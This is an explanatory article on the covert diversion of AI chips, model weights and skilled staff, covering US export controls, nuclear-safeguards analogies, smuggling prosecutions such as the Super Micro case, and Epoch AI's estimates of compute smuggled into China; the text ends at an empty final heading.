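# Covert diversion of AI compute, models and skilled staff

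## What is covert diversion of AI resources?

Covert diversion of AI resources means secretly moving AI chips, models or skilled staff away from the user, place or purpose that others have authorized or believe to be the true one. Building an advanced AI system requires chips, models and skilled staff, and governments and companies have written rules about these resources that work only if somebody knows roughly who has them.

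In December 2025 the technology outlet The Information reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had developed a new model using thousands of Nvidia chips that had been dismantled overseas and brought into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that the idea seemed far-fetched, according to Prothom Alo's *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*. Complaints about models usually concern copying, and the US government has accused Chinese laboratories of training systems to mimic American ones. Diversion of staff could involve an engineer who joins what looks like a small local consultancy, while the work actually goes to a foreign laboratory that could not lawfully have hired the engineer under its own name.

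### Compute, models and their units

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. It comes mainly from specialized chips, thousands of which work together in data centers. Training is the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model to answer questions without repeating the training. The same chips can do both, so a data center that answers customers' questions one month can train a new model the next without looking any different from outside.

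A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is a total, in FLOP, while the speed of a chip is a rate, in FLOP per second. The Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 that has become the common yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision usual in training. Suppose that a developer gets 40% of that in practice. Then 100,000 H100s deliver

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

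or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list four proposed international agreements that would prohibit training runs above some total, and the totals range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. On the same assumption a cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the lowest of these limits in a month, whereas the highest would keep 100,000 of them busy for more than nine months.

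Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. The unit measures only arithmetic performance. The H20, which Nvidia designed mainly for the Chinese market, equals only about a seventh of an H100e, but it has faster memory than the H100, which helps a good deal in running models.

An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, excluding building cooling, which is roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100e.

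### Four things a resource can leave

Diverters can take chips out of a legal export channel by deceiving the government that licenses exports. They typically use a pass-through company, a firm that buys goods in its own name to send them on to a hidden buyer.

Covert diversion can also transfer a resource outside the organization that owns it. For example, someone may copy a developer's weights, or sign up as an ordinary customer and train a rival model on the answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models. It becomes diversion when a customer hides their identity or purpose from an owner who would have refused.

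If an international agreement required states to report their chips and data centers, a state that left a data center off its report would be covertly diverting compute. Such agreements on AI are still proposals, so there are no real cases of this form of diversion yet, only analogies and estimates.

In the fourth form, a company diverts resources from the purpose it has announced. A developer tells its board, a regulator or the public that a cluster serves customers or does safety research, then secretly uses part of it to train something else. The chips stay in the same place under the same owner, and the company may have broken no law. This use counts as diversion because it makes the company's statement false, so a company that had announced no purpose could not divert resources in this sense.

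The last case shows that resources can be diverted without being moved. Carlson (2022) makes the same point about nuclear material in *IAEA safeguards*, noting that "diversion" in ordinary English includes use for a different purpose, and that nobody has to show the material physically moved from a permitted activity to a forbidden one.

### The American chip controls

The export channel at issue is mostly American because American companies, above all Nvidia, design the chips that AI developers most want. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced license requirements for exports to China of advanced chips and of other goods bound for supercomputers. Chip designers could still sell China chips designed to fall just below the limits. A year later, the bureau's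 *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) added a second limit, on performance relative to chip area, and extended the license requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia (2025) that the H20 needed a license too, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy, moving exports to China of the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Among other conditions, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive of the same product, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen whoever uses them remotely.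 Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin lines, remain off limits.

### Where the definition stops

Licensed sales are not diversion, however large. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes licensing data, released by a congressional committee, showing that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Whether or not the policy was wise, nobody was misled about where those chips were going. The type of chip does not determine whether a shipment is diversion, since licensing also depends on the destination. A Chinese company can apply for H200s in Shanghai with some hope of success, but an application to send the same chips to its subsidiary in Malaysia still meets a presumption of denial.

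Lawful cloud rental is also not covert diversion, because using a loophole openly deceives nobody. For years the Bureau's published advice was that a firm renting out computing capacity exports nothing, because it ships no goods, software or technology to the user; WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the passage. Chips could therefore sit in the Malaysian region of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as the investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP. Critics call this a loophole, and since November 2026 a new rule has required licenses for the larger arrangements.

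The same goes for an engineer who changes employers under a truthful contract, and for ordinary trade secrecy. A company that declines to reveal how many chips it owns has not given a false account. Its silence counts as diversion only if it has a duty to report, or if the silence leaves an earlier statement uncorrected when that statement is now false.

Some cases are harder to classify. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an has been on the Entity List since 2001. Foreign organizations on this US list may not receive controlled goods without a license. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*, Reuters found Chinese procurement records showing that the university bought two H200s from a local supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, and signed five contracts in 2026 to rent capacity on H200s and other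 Nvidia chips. The university, Nvidia and the Bureau did not respond to requests for comment.

A purchase can be covert even if the buyer records it where journalists can read it, because what matters is whether it was hidden from whoever gave the authorization, here the American licensing office. The two chips the university bought were diverted if they entered China without a license, or under one that named a different user, even though the university recorded the purchase openly. The rentals are harder to classify. Renting was not in itself an export, but a buyer who obtains H200s under the January 2026 conditions must keep unauthorized parties, such as those on the Entity List, from using them remotely. Whether the five rental contracts amount to diversion depends on which chips were rented and under what authorization, if any, they were supplied.

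The other hard case is a data center outside China that imports its chips lawfully, serves local clients for a year or two, and then rents most of its capacity to a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the November 2026 rule, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization when their use changes. An operator who applies for that authorization is not diverting the chips, but one who brings in the same customer through an intermediary and keeps the parent company's name out of the files is. Because the chips never move, a check on their location would not reveal the diversion.

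### Declared material and undeclared sites

The closest precedent for an international count of AI chips is inspectors' count of nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons report all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the reports. The IAEA distinguishes several ways of cheating in its safeguards glossary. For most states, diversion means removing material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Misuse covers undeclared production at a declared plant, such as placing unreported uranium in an inspected reactor to make plutonium. An undeclared facility is one that the state was required to report but did not.

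Nuclear inspectors can detect diversion from a known store by weighing the material and comparing it with the records, but a secret plant has no records to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that when the inspection system focused on declared facilities, inspectors repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, though every hidden program was either discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. The near miss in Iraq led governments to strengthen the system, and since the 1990s inspectors have also looked for what states leave out of their reports.

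Carlson argues that diversion covers all the nuclear material a state should have declared, not only the material it did declare. The agency's 2001 glossary described diversion as the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility. Under that definition alone, a state could escape the ban on weapons by declaring nothing. Covert diversion of compute should be defined as broadly as Carlson defines nuclear diversion, so that a hidden data center counts if an agreement requires it to be declared. The phrase "purposes unknown" is also useful for compute. Nuclear inspectors seldom find a bomb; they find material that a state cannot account for. Inspectors looking for 5,000 missing chips would probably also struggle to prove what the chips were used for. Carlson argues that inspectors may conclude that diversion has occurred when the evidence makes it more likely than not and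 the state has no reasonable explanation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work similarly for AI. The party that checks compliance (the verifier) must confirm three things about the party under inspection (the prover): its declared computations were what it reported, its known data centers did nothing else, and it has no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for hidden capacity the part most likely to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks.

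How well the nuclear comparison holds depends on the resource. According to Baker, the focus is on uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step toward a bomb, and because the material's rarity and radioactivity make it unusually easy to track. Chips fit the first reason fairly well. They are physical, hard to make and come through a very narrow supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines.

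The second half fits AI chips badly. Chips give off no radiation for a border detector to pick up, and there are millions of them. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips and could name the owners of about 15.7 million. Chips also have no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level to suggest what they are for. And as training methods improve, a forbidden result takes fewer chips, so a stock too small to worry about today may be large enough in a few years.

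Models and skills have little in common with fissile material. Model weights are a file, and a thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Distillation doesn't require the file, because it trains a new model on a large number of the original model's answers. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) points out that the November 2026 rule that tightened chip licensing also removed the US export control on model weights, so if weights are stolen, the owner has more grounds for complaint than any licensing office. An engineer's knowledge is even harder to count, since the engineer can use it for a second employer without the first one losing it, but the engineer can also decide to tell someone about the diversion.

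## How have banned chips reached China?

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three people connected with Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993 and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer." According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers at the direction of the three in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and the group diverted servers to China without a license. Prosecutors give a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million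 worth allegedly went to China.

Only Sun has pleaded guilty. On October 8, 2026, Sun admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and pleaded guilty to a fourth count of obstructing justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, gives March 2027 as the trial date. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and later reports conflict. Bloomberg wrote in May that Chang had pleaded not guilty, but UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reported in October that Chang had still not appeared in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that such a scheme existed, but it does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang,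 and much of the detail below is still alleged.

### The order and the buyer's word

The servers at issue held Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, which required an American license to send to China, so the order had to come from a buyer outside China. Prosecutors call the buyer Company-1 and say that Liaw and Chang, who worked with brokers serving customers in China, told its executives what to order. Company-1 quickly became Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer in the world, bringing in about $99.7 million in a single quarter of 2024, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*.

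Bloomberg has identified the companies that prosecutors did not name. In *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), carried by The Star, it identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm involved in Thailand's national AI effort, and the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several final customers. The identification relies on unnamed sources, but import records partly support it. OBON's server imports fell and rose at about the times when, according to the indictment, Super Micro paused and resumed shipments to Company-1. American authorities have not publicly accused either firm. Alibaba denies any business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Bloomberg could not reach OBON for comment.

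Before Super Micro released servers on this scale, its compliance staff had to accept that Company-1 would use them itself. Someone has to verify a buyer's statement about the end user. Prosecutors allege that the defendants helped Company-1's executives prepare false records and, when compliance staff asked questions, traded draft answers over encrypted messaging apps. The staff seem to have asked where Company-1 would put the servers. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases that showed enough data-center space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

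If the indictment is right, Super Micro's compliance staff twice noticed the right customer, although Fortune (2026) quoted the opinion that the compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme. The team audited Company-1 and paused its shipments in October 2024, after the rapid rise in sales. It paused them again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. The $510 million in sales followed over roughly three weeks, about five times what Company-1 had spent in that whole quarter of 2024. On the prosecutors' account, the staff lacked the power to keep blocking shipments, since the defendants pressed some of them to approve shipments and one defendant was a founder with a seat on the board.

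The rush likely had a commercial reason too. In the spring of 2025, the US government was about to require permits for AI chip sales to Thailand, which gave anyone who wanted to move servers through Bangkok a reason to hurry. The requirement was part of a worldwide framework that the Trump administration dropped before it took effect.

### The shipment

Workers in the United States assembled many of the servers, which then went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and on to Company-1. A logistics company there repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. If Company-1 was a Thai firm, the journey as far as Bangkok needed no American license at the time. Only the last leg needed one, and nobody applied, so the licensing office had no application to refuse. Its rules covered the whole trip in principle, but in practice only a salesman's colleagues and the people who packed the boxes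 were in a position to apply them.

Since November 19, 2026, high-end AI chips have needed a license to go to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exemption for American companies and their subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. An official would now see an order like Company-1's before the servers left, but the applicant could attach the same false lease, and the official might not detect it.

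### What the inspectors saw

Super Micro's auditors returned in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers were gone and the defendants had filled the warehouses with thousands of non-working copies. Chang had allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and Company-1 paid for off-site entertainment for one of the visitors. A few days after the audit, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. The hold was still in place when prosecutors filed the indictment.

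In December 2025 Commerce carried out its own check, a post-shipment verification, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for it. They unpacked dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and put the dummies back in the manufacturer's boxes. Prosecutors also say that Sun lied to a Commerce officer during the visit.

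The Justice Department describes an attempt to pass the December inspection by deception, made when the hold was already four months old. The indictment followed three months later, so the attempt should not be counted as a second successful deception. The visit may well have helped to build the case, but it came too late to keep the chips out of China, because the servers sold in April and May had left more than half a year earlier.

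The method was also weak because counting boxes and comparing serial numbers only checks labels, which can be removed. Trying to switch on a dummy that did not work would have exposed it.

The disputed report about DeepSeek describes a scheme that even this check would have missed. According to The Information's unnamed sources, real Nvidia servers were installed in data centers in countries that could lawfully receive them and passed inspection there. Smugglers then took them apart and brought them into China. The inspectors would have seen working machines in the right place, so their report would have been accurate when they wrote it. Nvidia dismissed the idea as far-fetched but said it would still follow up any tip.

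The Super Micro charges, which came three months later, weaken one part of that answer. People who would build thousands of fake servers for an audit might also dismantle real ones after an audit, which is in some ways simpler. But smugglers' willingness to do this is not evidence against DeepSeek. No server from the Super Micro case has been publicly traced to DeepSeek, and the allegation against it still rests on anonymous testimony.

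### Buying inside the United States

Other smugglers bought chips from within the United States instead of using a foreign buyer. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into one such network. Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, had both pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

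The Wire China traced one of the orders through the court papers. On January 15, 2025, a company named Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid the computer maker Lenovo $1.5 million as the deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, server boards that each held eight chips. The order included 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split it into three transactions, starting with 32 boards. A supplier's regulatory filings describe Fortune Global as a subsidiary of Shengda, which did not respond to The Wire China's questions.

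The order comes to about $23,000 per chip. At that price, $160 million would buy roughly 6,900 chips, but the sum includes attempted exports, so fewer may have reached China. The seller saw this as a domestic sale to a customer in Texas, which needs no export license and no statement to the licensing office. The hidden buyer was easiest to see in the bank records, where the matching payments showed within two days whose money it was.

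The Florida case was similar but smaller. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced charges against two American citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, in *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that they bought chips through a Tampa company that presented itself as a real-estate business but never dealt in real estate. A supplier that looked up the company might have questioned why a real-estate business needed the chips. About 400 A100s, an older Nvidia model, allegedly reached China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025, and law enforcement stopped two further shipments of newer chips.

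In a third American case, from March 2026, the scheme failed at the ordering stage. Prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to get controlled chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. The order was for 750 servers, at about $170 million. Bloomberg calls the scheme thwarted, and an Nvidia spokesperson, referring to it, said the company's diligence had "led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers." The route was much like the one in the Super Micro case, but here there is no allegation that a senior person at the supplier was helping the buyer.

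The price in the Thailand case, about $227,000 per server, helps estimate how many servers the Super Micro case involved. An FBI official announcing the Super Micro charges spoke of "hundreds of servers", while prosecutors described thousands of dummy servers. At $227,000 each, $510 million would buy about 2,250 servers. The true number may be lower because servers with the newer B200 cost more, but "hundreds" seems to be an understatement.

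Taiwan has also begun to prosecute. In August 2026 its prosecutors charged nine people over 74 servers, which would contain about 600 chips if each held the usual eight. That is a tiny number compared with Company-1's purchases, but Taiwan's courts can reach brokers and employees who never enter the United States. This seems useful given the American prosecutors' difficulty with Chang.

### Megaspeed and the missing count

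The evidence about the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed is of a different kind, a gap between two counts. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip discussed throughout, but Nvidia catalogued about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so are not necessarily in China. Some could have been in transit, in storage or at sites Nvidia had not visited, and the two counts may not cover the same dates. If Megaspeed has nothing to hide, it ought to be able to show where the chips are.

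Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the companies had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers then went somewhere else. They could not find this out from papers filed in Singapore. They needed records from the country that had supplied the servers and from the countries where the servers might have ended up, but they say they got little.

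The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, but the ministry says Singapore first learned of American interest in the company on June 24, 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security carried out a post-shipment verification there. Megaspeed agreed to the visit voluntarily. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it does prosecute people for deceiving suppliers. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four individuals and four companies with offenses that include fraud over server purchases.

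Much of the attention has gone to Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge her over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning for this and barred her from returning to Singapore. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, and none of the six has been in the country since it began.

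In November 2026 the American Commerce and Justice departments confirmed they were investigating Megaspeed for possible crimes, and on November 23 Commerce put it and six related firms on the Entity List. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The government lists companies it considers a diversion risk, but no court has found that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

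### What the suppliers say they knew

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and said the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer."

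Huang added in written testimony that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it suspected would divert them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. Even if that is true, a great deal of smuggling could still have occurred, because a seller's suspicions depend on how closely it checks, and Nvidia often sells to server makers that then sell to other buyers. The Super Micro indictment describes such a chain.

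Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling in the Megaspeed case and was still investigating. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) also reports him saying that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after somebody blocked some of the inspections. Because of those blocked inspections, Nvidia's failure to find proof is only weak evidence that no smuggling took place. Nvidia made the no-sale decision in June 2025, a month after investigators had asked for its Megaspeed sales records. But Huang testified that he learned of the American investigation sometime in 2024 and first suspected chip diversion "around 2025," according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Nvidia therefore kept Megaspeed as a large customer for some months after Huang knew that the government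 was investigating it.

After the March indictment, an Nvidia spokesperson also called diversion "a losing proposition across the board," because Nvidia gives no service or support for diverted systems. Lack of support is a drawback, particularly in a large cluster where parts fail every week. But if the charges are true, buyers in China accepted that drawback for half a billion dollars' worth of servers in three weeks.

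Super Micro presents itself as a victim. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said that nobody at the company was involved apart from those named in the indictment. In August 2026, after an independent review, Super Micro announced that its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme. The charges partly support this account, since they allege that the defendants deceived the company's compliance team. But they also raise doubts about the company's controls, because one defendant was a senior vice president and director, and it is hard to design a compliance system that can withstand deception by the people it reports to.

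Singapore's ministry also says that Super Micro gave police "limited cooperation" in the Megaspeed investigation, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 produced little. Super Micro replied that it had engaged with every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed had never been its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore's AI chips probe?*. That denial covers direct sales but does not settle whether Megaspeed got Super Micro servers through another buyer, which is closer to what the Singapore police were trying to learn.

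### Profit and the Chinese state

Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, said the Super Micro defendants acted "all to drive sales and generate revenues," and the announcement contains no allegation that a Chinese official gave instructions. Hsu and the Florida defendants also look like traders who bought wherever they could and resold to whoever paid. None of these schemes required a state to organize it. Brokers could make a living from resale because the chips were scarce in China but sold openly a short flight away.

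However, the sellers' motives are very weak evidence of who the buyers were. A broker seeking a profit will sell to a private laboratory or a military institute, and may not know which of them is behind an order. Prosecutors have mostly not named the final customers. The record is therefore fairly strong evidence that middlemen sold the chips for profit, but it provides almost no basis for estimating how many went to the Chinese state.

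The closest thing to a link with the Chinese state is the allegation against Alice Huang. According to media reports, American intelligence officials have determined that she passed information to Chinese intelligence officers. Beijing denies it, the American broadcaster NPR could not verify the claims, and nobody has publicly charged her. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Jensen Huang, who had an affair with her, denied giving her confidential information and told the senators that he did not believe she was a spy. Even if she passed information, that would not show that she directed chips to China on anyone's orders, and neither government has publicly presented evidence that she did.

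There is better evidence that Chinese authorities could have known about the smuggling and let it happen. Bloomberg reports that the Chinese parent company of one official Nvidia partner disclosed to Beijing that it had obtained Super Micro servers with banned Nvidia chips. A firm that expected punishment at home would be unlikely to have disclosed this. For anyone worried about a secret state project, toleration may matter as much as direction, because a government that leaves the brokers alone can buy from them when it needs to without running a smuggling ring itself.

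Chips used for military purposes may also have been bought legally. On the day of the hearing, senators asked about a CNBC report that the Chinese satellite company Chang Guang had used 16 Nvidia A800 chips to train an image-analysis model. CNBC linked the company's satellites to Iranian surveillance of American bases. Nvidia designed the A800 for the Chinese market and sold it there legally until 2023, but nobody has established when Chang Guang's chips were bought.

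## How much compute has been smuggled?

The smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists have made public total nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and nobody knows how many other cases there were. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public study of the question, estimates the total at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips physically smuggled into China, not chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

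Smuggled chips leave a legal supply chain outside China and then reach users inside China, so Epoch estimates the amount of smuggled compute in two ways, from reports of chips going missing abroad (diversion) and from reports of chips on sale in China (resale). Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this to produce a distribution of totals.

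### Adding up the cases

The diversion path starts from a list of twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. For the Super Micro case, Epoch estimates that $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 80,000 chips and assumes that half were B200s. A B200 does roughly 2.5 times the arithmetic of an H100, so 40,000 B200s and 40,000 older chips come to about 140,000 H100e. The 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia had not found, mostly from the same Blackwell generation as the B200, come to about 111,000 H100e. The other ten cases range from a college student with six chips to an alleged 10,000 chips, and together add only about 30,000 H100e. The whole list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

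Two cases therefore account for almost nine-tenths of the sum, and both are still in dispute. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. But they also allege that Company-1 had no room for most of what it bought, so Epoch uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the diverted amount. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, gives a separate reason to think that most of the servers left Thailand. They would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and the country has only a few hundred.

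Epoch's estimate for Megaspeed ranges from zero to 50,000 chips, and later news has made the low end more plausible. Nvidia has since said that it visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it has not said how many it found there. But Grunewald notes that Nvidia told American officials it had visited eight data center operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia also has an obvious interest in the answer, and a published count by site would be much stronger evidence than its assurance.

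### The detection rate

Epoch makes two more corrections. It multiplies by about 80% to allow for false or inflated reports, then divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggled compute that is publicly known. Its central estimate of that rate is about 25%, or about three undetected chips for every chip in a known case.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch drew on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and argues that smuggled chips should be easier to detect than some other illicit goods. Even if border officers miss a shipment, investigators who later catch a repeat smuggler can reconstruct years of earlier shipments from the records. That seems right for a firm like Company-1, which left invoices and audit files, but it is less convincing for a trader who carries a few dozen chips at a time and keeps no records.

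A calculation by hand shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. At full value, the list gives 282,000 × 0.8, or about 226,000 H100e, which is then divided by the detection rate. The middle column below counts Super Micro at three-quarters of its listed value and Megaspeed at half, the midpoints of Epoch's ranges. The last column omits Megaspeed.

| Assumed detection rate | All cases at full value | Super Micro at 75%, Megaspeed at 50% | Super Micro at 75%, Megaspeed at zero |
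|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million H100e | 1.53 million | 1.09 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 | 430,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 | 140,000 |

Epoch's own simulation of this path has a median of about 530,000 H100e, not far from the middle column, and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simulation and the table differ because the table keeps every input fixed, while the simulation varies them all at once. A run that draws a low detection rate may also draw few Megaspeed chips, which partly offsets the effect of the low rate. The simulation also assigns probabilities to the outcomes, whereas the table gives all three rows equal prominence. Detection rates of 10% and 80% are at the edges of Epoch's range, so the simulation seldom draws rates beyond them.

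Because the calculation divides by the rate, lowering the rate changes the estimate more than raising it does. In the middle column, lowering the rate from 25% to 10% adds about 920,000 H100e, while raising it from 25% to 80% removes only about 420,000. This is why the published interval extends much further above the median than below it.

Epoch also gives two different ranges for the detection rate. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. At 60%, the middle column would show about 255,000 H100e instead of 190,000. The discrepancy therefore affects the low end of the estimate but hardly changes the median or the high end.

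A harder problem is that dividing by a single rate assumes undiscovered smuggling resembles discovered smuggling. Large schemes may well be easier to notice than small ones. If so, most of the large ones may already be public, and multiplying the Super Micro case by four would add three schemes of its size that never existed. But investigations stay secret for a long time. Seven months passed between the hold on Company-1's shipments and the indictment, so a list compiled in April 2026 was bound to miss some cases from 2025.

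In November 2026, The Information alleged that a network of companies in China and Singapore had helped move about 240,000 H100s, H200s and A100s, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Reuters could not verify the allegation, and it is unclear how many of the chips were also among Megaspeed's purchases. Even if the report is accurate, adding 240,000 to Epoch's 660,000 would count most of these chips twice, because Epoch's estimate already allowed for several hundred thousand H100e that nobody had reported.

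### Counting the sellers

Estimates based on resale inside China don't require knowing what share of smuggling is detected. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there, and dealers advertise. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. One dealer told the Times of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

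From such reports, Epoch estimates that there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. At roughly the geometric mean of each range, 75 vendors selling 1,560 chips each would sell 117,000 chips. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through the market, because some buyers arrange their own smuggling, and this raises the total to about 143,000. The extremes are far apart, with 38 vendors at the lowest volume selling fewer than 8,000 chips and 150 at the highest selling 1.8 million.

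Epoch's range for the number of vendors is wider for 2025, at 20 to 200, because reporters wrote less about how many there were. Epoch also allows for much larger sellers between April and July of that year, when the US government had blocked the H20 and the Financial Times reported more than $1 billion in smuggled sales. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million of that.

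The resale path gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100e over both years, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its weakness is that it relies on dealers' claims. Dealers have reason to exaggerate to attract customers, and a chip that passes between brokers may be counted twice. But the resale path can catch chips that the diversion path misses, such as one that left Malaysia unnoticed and later appeared in a Shenzhen shop. The two results overlap, which gives some support to both. The support would be stronger if the evidence were separate, but five of the twelve diversion cases also appear on Epoch's resale list, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the Super Micro scheme.

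### The combined figure

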